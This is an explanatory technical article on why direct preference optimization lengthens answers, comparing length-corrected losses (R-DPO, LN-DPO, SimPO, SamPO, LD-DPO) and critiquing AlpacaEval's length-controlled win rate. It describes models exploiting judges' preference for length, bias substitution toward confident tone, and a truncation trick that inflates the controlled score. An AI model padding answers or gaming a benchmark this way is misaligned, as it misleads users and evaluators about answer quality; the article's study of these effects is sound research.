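# Do length-corrected forms of direct preference optimization improve answers or only shorten them?

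## Why does preference training make answers longer, and what would count as fixing it?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on choices between better and worse answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. Models trained with DPO often write longer answers than the ones they learned from. In 2024 several research groups published versions of DPO that correct for length, including R-DPO, SimPO, SamPO and LD-DPO, and reported better answers in fewer words. It is hard to tell whether the answers improved or only got shorter, because people often prefer the longer of two answers, sometimes with good reason.

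### How DPO works

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce example answers. The SFT model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person or another model marks the better one. Each prompt $x$, with its chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ ($w$ for "win" and $l$ for "lose"), forms a preference pair. Developers often reuse a public collection of pairs instead of creating their own.

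Two copies of the SFT model take part in DPO. One stays frozen and serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The other, $\pi_\theta$, changes during training. The expression $\pi(y \mid x)$ stands for the probability that a model gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Training minimizes this loss:

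$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\hat{r}(x, y_w) - \hat{r}(x, y_l)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\hat{r}$ is the implicit reward of an answer. The implicit reward is the difference between the answer's log probabilities under the two models, multiplied by a positive number $\beta$ that the developer sets:

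$$\hat{r}(x, y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

An answer's implicit reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The loss falls as the chosen answer's implicit reward increases relative to the rejected answer's.

The formula assumes the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their true rewards. It also assumes the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximize reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model. The optimal model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the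 reward $r$ gives the implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, which is why DPO needs no reward model. A lower $\beta$ penalizes drift less, so the same difference in reward justifies a larger departure from the reference model.

Each training step uses a formula with no explicit length term to raise the log probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. Both changes carry the same weight, which is largest when the implicit reward ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one.

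### The evidence that DPO lengthens answers

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of length exploitation in DPO, in which a model raises its preference score by writing more without answering better. At the time, nine of the ten top models on a leading open-model ranking used DPO. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. The group trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on each dataset at three values of $\beta$ and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. These answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a lower $\beta$ made them longer.

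A four-token length gap in the training data cannot double the length of answers through imitation alone, so Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers written by the trained models. They think the implicit reward extrapolates badly because the data contain few very long answers, so training does little to constrain their scores.

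Answers also grew longer early in training. In one run on the dialogues, they reached almost twice the SFT length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate (the share of comparisons it won, with GPT-4 as judge) peaked at that point, while length kept rising. In one sample, the prompt asked whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The SFT model answered "No." The DPO model suggested buying a driver's manual for about $60 and went on to the environmental benefits of less plastic packaging. The researchers picked their samples to show DPO losing, so this one illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how common it is.

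More recent results also show answers getting longer, but by less. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained two models on MultiPref, a dataset of human judgments. Average answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 310 to 378 in the 8-billion-parameter model. But answers don't always get longer. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that answers from a 13-billion-parameter SFT model grew from 262 to 372 tokens, while those from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through preference training, stayed at about 421.

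### Biased labels or a biased loss

The older explanation is that the training labels overvalue length and DPO learns from them as it should. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied RLHF on three datasets and found that always picking the longer answer would match the labels 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time. Those preferences are mild, but reward models trained on the data relied on length far more. On one dataset, of questions answered from the web, only 2% of the reward gained in training remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. Labels from models may favor length more than labels from people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model make answers wordier while keeping their other features as constant as possible. Preference models picked the wordier version about 60% of the time,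 and length was one of the two features on which language models acting as judges differed most from human majorities.

The other explanation is that the loss itself causes the lengthening. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term per token, so a longer answer has more terms. Lu and colleagues argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of a chosen answer that is longer than its rival and underestimates the reward of one that is shorter. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* by taking the derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's probability. The ratio of the chosen answer's derivative to the rejected answer's has the size $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so the longer answer is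 usually much less probable. Training therefore mainly raises the probability of the chosen answer when that answer is longer, but mainly lowers the probability of the rejected answer when that one is longer, which does not teach the model to write the short one. The derivation is less decisive than it looks, because the two answers carry equal weight in terms of log probabilities, which Rafailov and colleagues use. Length still matters on that scale, because more tokens contribute to the longer answer's gradient.

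Experiments suggest that both the labels and the loss contribute. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o produced answers about 200 characters longer than DPO on pairs labelled by the size of the model that wrote each answer. To test the loss, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. A 13-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks after ordinary DPO on the first subset and 40.6 after ordinary DPO on the second. When they instead trained on the second subset with a loss that counts the same number of tokens from both answers, the average was 49.7. The pairs were the same, so the loss must have caused part of the drop. But the model had also scored 49.7 before any preference training, so the corrected loss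 prevented damage on that subset without adding much, and the benchmarks measured accuracy rather than length.

The two causes probably compound each other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey, attributes the problem to biased rewards combined with too weak a tie to the reference model, which fits the finding that a lower $\beta$ lengthens answers. A correction recovers what the raters meant to the extent that the loss is at fault, but to the extent that the labels are at fault, it overrules them, and someone has to decide by how much.

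### Four possible outcomes

That decision is difficult because a longer answer is sometimes better. Singhal and colleagues grant that length may be legitimate to optimize, since it can reflect how informative an answer is. Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference labels cannot show whether long answers deserve some extra credit or every rater overvalues them by the same amount, because both cases predict exactly the same votes. A drop in token count is therefore not in itself a success or a failure. A correction to DPO could have any of four results, each requiring different evidence.

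The best result would be better answers at equal length. One can test for this by checking whether answers from a model trained with the length correction beat answers of about the same length from a model trained without it. Singhal and colleagues made this kind of comparison for RLHF by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide. A length-controlled win rate instead estimates statistically what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long answers.

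A more modest but still useful result would be equally good answers in fewer words. Token counts would fall while measures that don't reward length held steady, such as accuracy on questions with known answers or a reader's check that the necessary facts are still there.

If those measures fall along with the token count, the answers have become shorter and worse. A judge can miss this, so a high win rate and a low token count don't establish that the answers improved. Lu and colleagues trained a model with SimPO on the helpful-and-harmless dialogues and got answers averaging under 15 tokens. In one case, the dataset's preferred answer offered to provide some links, while the model replied only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred this model's answers to those of the SFT model 79% of the time.

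The remaining possibility is that a preference for another feature replaces the preference for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this bias substitution in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Features that raters like tend to occur together, so when training no longer favors longer answers, it may favor headings or a more certain tone instead. In their demonstration, which used reinforcement learning rather than DPO, a length penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Detecting bias substitution requires measuring several features besides length, before and after the correction. Such a shift can also accompany a real improvement, so it does not rule out the other results.

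Correcting a preference for length can turn it into a preference for brevity. Ferrara and colleagues test for this with the "held-out gap", which they measure on human judgments the model has not trained on. The gap is how much more accurately the model's implicit reward predicts the label when the two answers differ clearly in length than when they do not. Ordinary DPO gave gaps of 0.13 and 0.09 in their two models. A gap near zero, with accuracy intact on pairs of similar length, indicates that the implicit reward is no longer biased toward length. They read a negative gap as a sign that the bias has reversed.

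Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of existing answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or went too far, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The differences appear only in what the model writes after training. None of the 30 published works they examined on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to certify success.

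## How does each correction change what the model learns from a pair?

The five corrections follow from different views of why DPO lengthens answers. R-DPO penalizes length. Length-normalized DPO (LN-DPO) and SimPO divide each answer's reward by its length. SamPO and LD-DPO limit how much the extra tokens of the longer answer count. All five change the quantity inside the logistic function of the loss, so working one preference pair through each shows where they differ.

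### The pair under plain DPO

Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Partway through training, the log ratio (the log probability under the trained model minus that under the reference model) averages 0.02 per token on the chosen answer and 0.03 on the rejected one. The log ratios for the full answers are therefore 6 and 3, which means training has made the chosen answer about 400 times as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected answer about 20 times as likely. Multiplying these log ratios by $\beta = 0.1$ gives implicit rewards of 0.6 and 0.3. Their difference, 0.3, is the pair's logit, $z$.

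For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-z)\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w^t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l^t)\Bigr]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $y^t$ is its $t$-th token, whose probability depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ is the example weight. It lies between 0 and 1, and here it is 0.43.

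Every token inside the brackets has the same coefficient, and the chosen answer contributes three times as many terms as the rejected one. A correction can change the example weight, the coefficients of individual tokens, or both.

### R-DPO: a penalty per token

The R-DPO loss adds the difference in length to the logit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\hat{r}(x, y_w) - \hat{r}(x, y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\bigr)\bigr]$$

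Park and colleagues derive their length correction by subtracting a penalty $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the usual RLHF objective. The rest of the derivation is the same as for DPO, with $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r(x,y)$, which adds $\alpha|y|$ to each answer's implicit reward.

R-DPO is right to raise the logit when the chosen answer is longer, though the sign can look wrong. The logit represents how much more the raters liked the chosen answer, and R-DPO attributes part of that preference to length in advance. This leaves less of the preference for the implicit reward to account for, so the model learns less from the pair. In the example, $\alpha = 0.005$ and 200 extra tokens add 1.0, so the logit rises to 1.3 and the example weight falls to 0.21, about half its value under DPO.

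If the raters had preferred the short answer instead, the logit would be −0.3 under DPO and −1.3 under R-DPO, giving weights of 0.57 and 0.79. Park and colleagues describe the added term as a per-example learning rate that is lower when the longer answer won and higher when the shorter one did. The term doesn't change the bracketed part of the gradient, and each token of a long answer still counts in full.

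R-DPO treats $r$ as the reward behind the raters' choices, including any preference they have for length, and subtracts a fixed penalty from it for each token. This derivation does not depend on any flaw in the DPO loss. The penalty is the same whether the tokens are padding or a necessary step, and its effect depends on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$. If two answers have equal $r$ and equal probability under the reference model, but one is 200 tokens longer, the optimal model with the settings above makes the longer one $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely.

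### LN-DPO: the average log ratio

LN-DPO divides each answer's implicit reward by its number of tokens, so that the average log ratio replaces the total:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\hat{r}(x, y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat{r}(x, y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, and Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed length-normalized DPO at about the same time. Meng, Xia and Chen had already used the same division in a loss without a reference model. The name can be confusing because Lu and colleagues use "length-normed DPO" for a baseline they credit to Park and colleagues, whose loss contains no division.

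Dividing by length assumes that summing over tokens causes the bias. Ahrabian and colleagues grant that the reference model already offsets some of the effect of length, but point out that the variance of the log ratio grows as answers get longer. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a language model trained with this loss, gives the more familiar reason that a gap between summed rewards partly reflects length. However, division does more than cancel the growth in variance. If the log ratios of separate tokens were independent, the spread of their sum would grow with the square root of length, while the spread of their average would shrink at the same rate, so the longer answer's score would become the less noisy of the two.

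In the example, $\beta = 10$ gives a logit of $10 \times (0.02 - 0.03) = -0.1$ and an example weight of 0.52. LN-DPO now scores the rejected answer higher, even though training has raised the total probability of the chosen answer far more. It therefore gives this pair, whose chosen answer is the longer one, more weight than plain DPO does, whereas R-DPO gives it less.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that $\beta$ scales a per-token quantity under length normalization and a per-answer quantity in plain DPO. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a $\beta$ of 10 with length normalization therefore gives the same logits as a $\beta$ of 0.1 without it. The per-token quantities can become large. In an experiment in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) with $\beta = 0.5$, a reward margin of 7 corresponded to a log-ratio difference of 14 per token.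 The chosen answers stayed near their original probability, while the probability of the rejected ones fell by a factor of about 1.2 million per token. A wide length-normalized margin can thus come almost entirely from making the rejected answers improbable.

Length normalization also changes the gradient inside the brackets:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-z)\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

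Each token now has the coefficient $\beta/|y|$, which is 0.033 for the chosen answer and 0.1 for the rejected one before the example weight is applied. The coefficients in each answer sum to $\beta$. Meng and colleagues see this as a way to stop long answers from dominating DPO training, but it also means that a token in a long answer contributes less to the update than a token in a short one. The coefficient of a token in a 1,000-token answer is 100 times smaller than in a 10-token answer.

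*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) objects to averaging reward over tokens. DPO derives from an objective that maximizes an answer's total reward, while the length-normalized version corresponds to maximizing the average reward per token. Adding a sentence that is useful, but less so than the rest of the answer, raises the total and lowers the average, so training on the average may favor stopping early. Adding length normalization to the paper's own token-weighted variant of DPO worsened its results on two chat benchmarks.

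### SimPO: the average log probability

SimPO removes the reference model and adds a target margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\bigr)\bigr], \qquad a_w = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}, \quad a_l = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers.

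Meng and colleagues wanted the training reward to match what guides a model when it generates text, which is roughly the average log probability of its tokens. DPO's implicit reward often ranks answers differently from that average. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, the chosen answer had a lower average log probability than the rejected one in almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. Their method also removes the reference model, which cut training time by about 20%.

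SimPO has no reference model, which makes dividing by length essential. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and the trained model's log probabilities average −1.0 and −0.9 per token. The sums are −300 and −90, and they differ mostly because the chosen answer is longer. If the reference model's sums are −306 and −93, plain DPO subtracts them and gets 6 and 3, which removes nearly all of the gap. Length normalization in SimPO therefore largely replaces a correction that DPO already had.

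Meng and colleagues' measurements fit this reading. They trained one model with SimPO, one with SimPO without length normalization and one with DPO, then computed the rank correlation between average log probability and length on held-out answers. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. The version without normalization also ended training with a negative reward difference on pairs whose chosen answer was shorter, so it learned little from them. Full SimPO reached a positive difference at every length gap. The correlation is a poor guide to how much a model writes, though, since the DPO model's answers were about as long as the SimPO models' or slightly shorter.

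With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the example's logit is $-2.0 + 1.8 - 1 = -1.2$ and its weight is 0.77. Most of the logit comes from the margin $\gamma$. Without it, the logit would be −0.2 and the weight 0.55. The margin does not depend on length and raises the weight of every pair. The weight drops to one half only when the chosen answer's average log probability exceeds the rejected answer's by $\gamma/\beta$, here 0.5.

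SimPO uses the same target margin for every pair. *α-DPO* (2024) replaces it with a margin fitted to each pair. Ahrabian and colleagues show that LN-DPO is equivalent to SimPO with a per-pair margin, equal to $\beta$ times the gap between the reference model's average log probabilities for the two answers. In the example those averages are −1.02 and −0.93, so the reference model favored the rejected answer by 0.09 per token before training. LN-DPO subtracts that 0.09 from the current gap of 0.1 and scores only the remaining 0.01, whereas SimPO trains the model to reverse the whole gap. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the reference-based margin could make LN-DPO less sensitive to wrong labels. The margin also ties the loss to the starting model. SimPO's loss has no such tie, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to limit drift.

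### SamPO: equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues also locate the fault in the sum, but they keep the sum and equalize the number of terms. Let $m$ be the length of the shorter answer. SamPO draws $m$ tokens at random from each answer, which gives the sets $S_w$ and $S_l$, and adds up the log ratios of those tokens only:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SamPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t \in S_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t)} - \beta\sum_{t \in S_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t)}\right)\right]$$

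The loss includes every token of the shorter answer. In the example, it uses all 100 rejected tokens and a random 100 of the 300 chosen ones, so the expected logit is $0.1 \times (2 - 3) = -0.1$, with a weight of 0.52.

This matches LN-DPO's result only because the shorter answer has 100 tokens. SamPO's expected logit is the difference in average log ratio multiplied by $\beta$ and by the length of the shorter answer. Pairs of long answers therefore still produce larger logits than pairs of short ones, unlike under LN-DPO. Lu and colleagues also considered averaging, then multiplying by the mean length of the two answers to restore the scale. They preferred sampling because averaging erases the variation among tokens.

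Sampling preserves that variation but adds noise. If the chosen answer's total of 6 came from 10 tokens with a log ratio of 0.6 each, and the other 290 contributed nothing, a draw containing one of the 10 would give a logit of −0.24, while a draw containing six would give 0.06 and reverse the ranking. The 200 tokens that SamPO leaves out also receive no gradient from the pair on that pass, however important they are.

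### LD-DPO: a discount on the tail

In LD-DPO the discount depends on where a token stands. Up to the length of the shorter answer, which Liu and colleagues call the public length, every token counts in full. Beyond it, each token's log probability counts only by a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, a different quantity from the $\alpha$ in R-DPO:

$$\log \hat{\pi}_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m}\log \pi_\theta(y^t) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{t=m+1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y^t)$$

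The modified probability $\hat{\pi}_\theta$ replaces $\pi_\theta$ in the DPO loss. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives plain DPO, and setting $\alpha = 0$ ignores the tail. Liu and colleagues attribute the length bias to the loss, but they also assume that the tail of a long answer mixes verbosity with content people want. The fraction $\alpha$ is a guess at the proportions and is the same for every pair.

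With $\alpha = 0.5$, the chosen answer's total falls from 6 to $2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$. The rejected answer's total stays at 3, so the chosen answer's lead shrinks to a third of its lead under DPO. The logit is 0.1 and the weight is 0.48. The discount applies only to the end of the longer answer, so it halves the influence of a closing caveat or a final result without reducing that of a wordy introduction.

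That calculation discounts the tail under both models, but Liu and colleagues write out the discount only for the trained model. Whether the reference model's tail is also discounted makes a large difference. If it kept its full weight, the log probabilities from the SimPO example would give a logit of 10.3, and the pair would have almost no effect on training.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the discount on chosen answers only, on rejected answers only and on both, then measured the length of the models' answers on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 test prompts. With plain DPO, answers averaged 393 tokens. Discounting only the chosen answers reduced this to 352, discounting only the rejected ones to 351 and discounting both to 308. Long rejected answers evidently matter as much as long chosen ones, at least in that model, although in Liu and colleagues' theory long chosen answers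 are mostly to blame.

Developers can now use two of these methods without writing code. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, lists length-normalized DPO as a loss type and LD-DPO's $\alpha$ as a setting. It does not list R-DPO or SamPO.

### The same pair under every loss

The last three columns of the table show the coefficient on each token's gradient, including the example weight, and the ratio of the two answers' summed coefficients. The size of a coefficient depends on $\beta$, so the useful comparison is between the chosen and rejected answers within a row.

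| Loss | Settings | Logit | Example weight | Per chosen token | Per rejected token | Chosen : rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 3 : 1 |
| R-DPO | β = 0.1, α = 0.005 | 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 3 : 1 |
| LN-DPO | β = 10 | −0.1 | 0.52 | 0.017 | 0.052 | 1 : 1 |
| SimPO | β = 2, γ = 1 | −1.2 | 0.77 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 1 : 1 |
| SamPO | β = 0.1 | −0.1 (expected) | 0.52 | 0.052 on 100 tokens, 0 on 200 | 0.052 | 1 : 1 |
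| LD-DPO | β = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.048 on the first 100, 0.024 on the rest | 0.048 | 2 : 1 |

R-DPO reduces how much the model learns from a pair when the longer answer won, but it doesn't change the balance between the two answers. The other losses rescore the pair and shift the balance toward the shorter answer's tokens. Only R-DPO systematically gives more weight to pairs that the shorter answer won. Swapping the labels in the example raises the pair's weight from 0.21 to 0.79 under R-DPO but lowers it slightly, from 0.52 to 0.48, under LN-DPO and SamPO. Under those two losses, the weight depends on which answer has the higher score per token, which can be the longer or the shorter one.

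The corrections also take effect at different times. At the first training step, the trained and reference models are identical, so every log ratio is zero. DPO, LN-DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO (with both models discounted) all start with a logit of 0 and a weight of 0.5, and differ only in their per-token coefficients. R-DPO's penalty already applies at this step, giving a logit of 1.0 and a weight of 0.27. Rescoring can change the logit and weight only after the two models diverge.

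### No loss contains a measure of quality

Each of these losses depends only on a label, two token counts and the probabilities that one or two models assign to the tokens. Suppose the chosen answer is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one in two different pairs. In one pair the extra tokens warn about a drug interaction, and in the other they restate the question. If the labels, lengths and token probabilities were the same, every loss in the table would weight the two pairs identically. A correction can therefore change how much length counts, but it can't separate useful extra text from padding.

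Each method relies on an assumption about the value of length. R-DPO applies a constant penalty per token, and LD-DPO counts a constant share of the tail. Some corrections outside DPO rely on stronger assumptions. Lamparth and colleagues note that one method for removing length bias from a reward model's scores after training is based on the assumption that true quality is independent of length, which is false wherever a fuller answer is better.

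The choice of assumption can determine whether answers end up shorter or longer than DPO's. When Ferrara and colleagues trained their two models on MultiPref, R-DPO removed 77 to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but the held-out gap went to −0.04 in both models, so the implicit reward now favored shorter answers. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's. This may be because, as in the worked pair, SamPO gives a long chosen answer with a low log ratio per token a larger example weight than DPO does, and training then continues to raise that answer's probability.

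## What does a length-controlled win rate measure, and what does it miss?

Much of the evidence for length-corrected DPO comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. The tested model answers 805 fixed prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own answer to the same prompt. For each pair, it estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

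AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data they analyzed. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, model builders had a reason to exploit that preference. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

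### The regression behind the score

To estimate the win rate at equal length, the length-controlled (LC) win rate, Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Bigl(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Bigl(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\Bigr)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Bigr)$$

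Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers to the prompt $x$. The model term represents the difference in overall strength. In the length term, $\phi$ measures how closely the verdicts follow length, and $\tanh$ levels off, so a length difference of three standard deviations has only slightly more effect than a difference of two. The prompt term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. Dubois and colleagues estimate each prompt's difficulty $\gamma_x$ once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model.

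To remove length, they set the length term to zero and average the remaining predictions over all prompts:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\sigma\bigl(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\bigr)\bigr]$$

Suppose the model term is −0.5 and $\phi$ is 0.8, and ignore the prompt term. If the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1) = 0.61$ and the predicted chance of winning is 53%. If the answer is one standard deviation shorter, the chance is 25%. The LC win rate is the chance at equal length, which is 38%.

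Dubois and colleagues checked the measure against Chatbot Arena, a website where people question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the human votes rose from 0.94 for the raw win rate to 0.98 for the LC win rate, although the improvement was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). The measure also became harder to manipulate, with GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the concise and detailed instructions now ranging from 41.9% to 51.6%. On the leaderboard, an older version of GPT-4 with short answers gained 20 places, while a Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were longer than the baseline's, lost eight.

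A correlation of 0.98 across a whole leaderboard is weaker support than it seems for comparing two training methods. The leaderboard ranged from GPT-4 Turbo down to small early chatbots, and almost any reasonable test would rank such different models correctly. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.92 with the Arena ranking on 20 leading models. Two copies of one 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same pairs with different losses, are likely to be even closer in quality than those 20 models.

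### Better content or fewer words

A higher LC win rate can mean that the content improved or that the answers now give the same content in fewer words. Suppose the answers of the model in the example are all about one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so that its raw win rate is 53% and its LC win rate is 38%. A length correction then shortens them to the baseline's length. If the judge rates the shorter answers lower by as much as the regression predicts, the raw win rate drops to 38% and the LC win rate stays at 38%. If the judge rates them as highly as the long ones, the raw win rate stays at 53% and the LC win rate rises to 53%.

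That 15-point gain could also have come from better content at the old length, in which case the raw win rate would have risen to 67%. The LC score is the same in both cases, so readers also need the raw win rate and the average length to tell them apart.

The score can also fall when answers lose no content. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels gave longer answers and did unexpectedly poorly on AlpacaEval 2. The paper attributes this to the length correction, which is plausible, but it did not test that explanation separately.

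Like the length-corrected losses, the regression cannot distinguish useful extra text from padding. If a model's longer answers win because they include a step that the shorter ones leave out, setting the length term to zero removes the credit for that step too. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge the method's simplifying assumption that one wants to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long.

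### When lengths barely overlap

Each model has a single length coefficient, $\phi$, so 100 extra words count the same on a yes-or-no question as on a request for a travel plan. The adjustment can therefore be right only on average. It also differs between models, because both $\phi$ and the standard deviation come from the tested model's own answers. As a result, two training methods with the same raw win rate and the same average length can get different LC scores.

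Estimating $\phi$ well requires prompts on which the two answers have similar lengths. Suppose the tested model's answers are longer by three standard deviations on average. Then $\tanh$ is above 0.96 on most prompts, and the length term is nearly constant. A model term of −0.5 with $\phi = 0.8$ predicts a raw win rate of about 57%, and so does a model term of 0.3 with $\phi = 0$. But the LC win rate is 38% in the first case and 57% in the second. Both fits match the verdicts almost equally well, so the LC win rate depends on a few unusual prompts and on how strongly the fitting procedure penalizes large values of $\phi$.

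Dubois and colleagues discourage large values of $\phi$ because they found a way to exploit the length correction. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. This nearly useless set had a raw win rate of 3.7% but an LC win rate of 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. A mild penalty on $\phi$ lowered the LC win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

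The problem also affects ordinary models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had three judges compare Claude Opus 4.5 with Qwen3-235B on the AlpacaEval prompts. Opus's answers averaged 1,471 characters and Qwen's 2,577, and Qwen had the higher raw win rate with all three judges. Ayyagari then controlled for length in two ways, once by keeping only the prompts where an answer was within 25% of the baseline's length and once with a logistic regression. With these controls, which model had the higher win rate depended on the judge and the method.

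### Comparing answers of matched length

One way to avoid the extrapolation is to compare answers that are actually similar in length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) do this with AdapAlpaca, their version of the benchmark. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five reference answers to every prompt, one of 0–200 words, one of 200–400 words and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares each of the tested model's answers with the reference answer from the same range.

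The design follows from their account of what judges reward, which splits an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability is how acceptable the answer is regardless of length, and covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure as conditional entropy and which grows with length. To test desirability, they altered GPT-4 Turbo's answers while keeping entropy roughly constant. Illogical, biased or toxic versions won far less than half of their comparisons with the originals, and so did answers pasted three times over, which are longer but contain nothing new. To test information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers, and the detailed ones won more often. So the judge doesn't reward length as such. But entropy is only a rough stand-in for information that a reader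 can use, and the group assumes, rather than derives, that the two components add up to quality.

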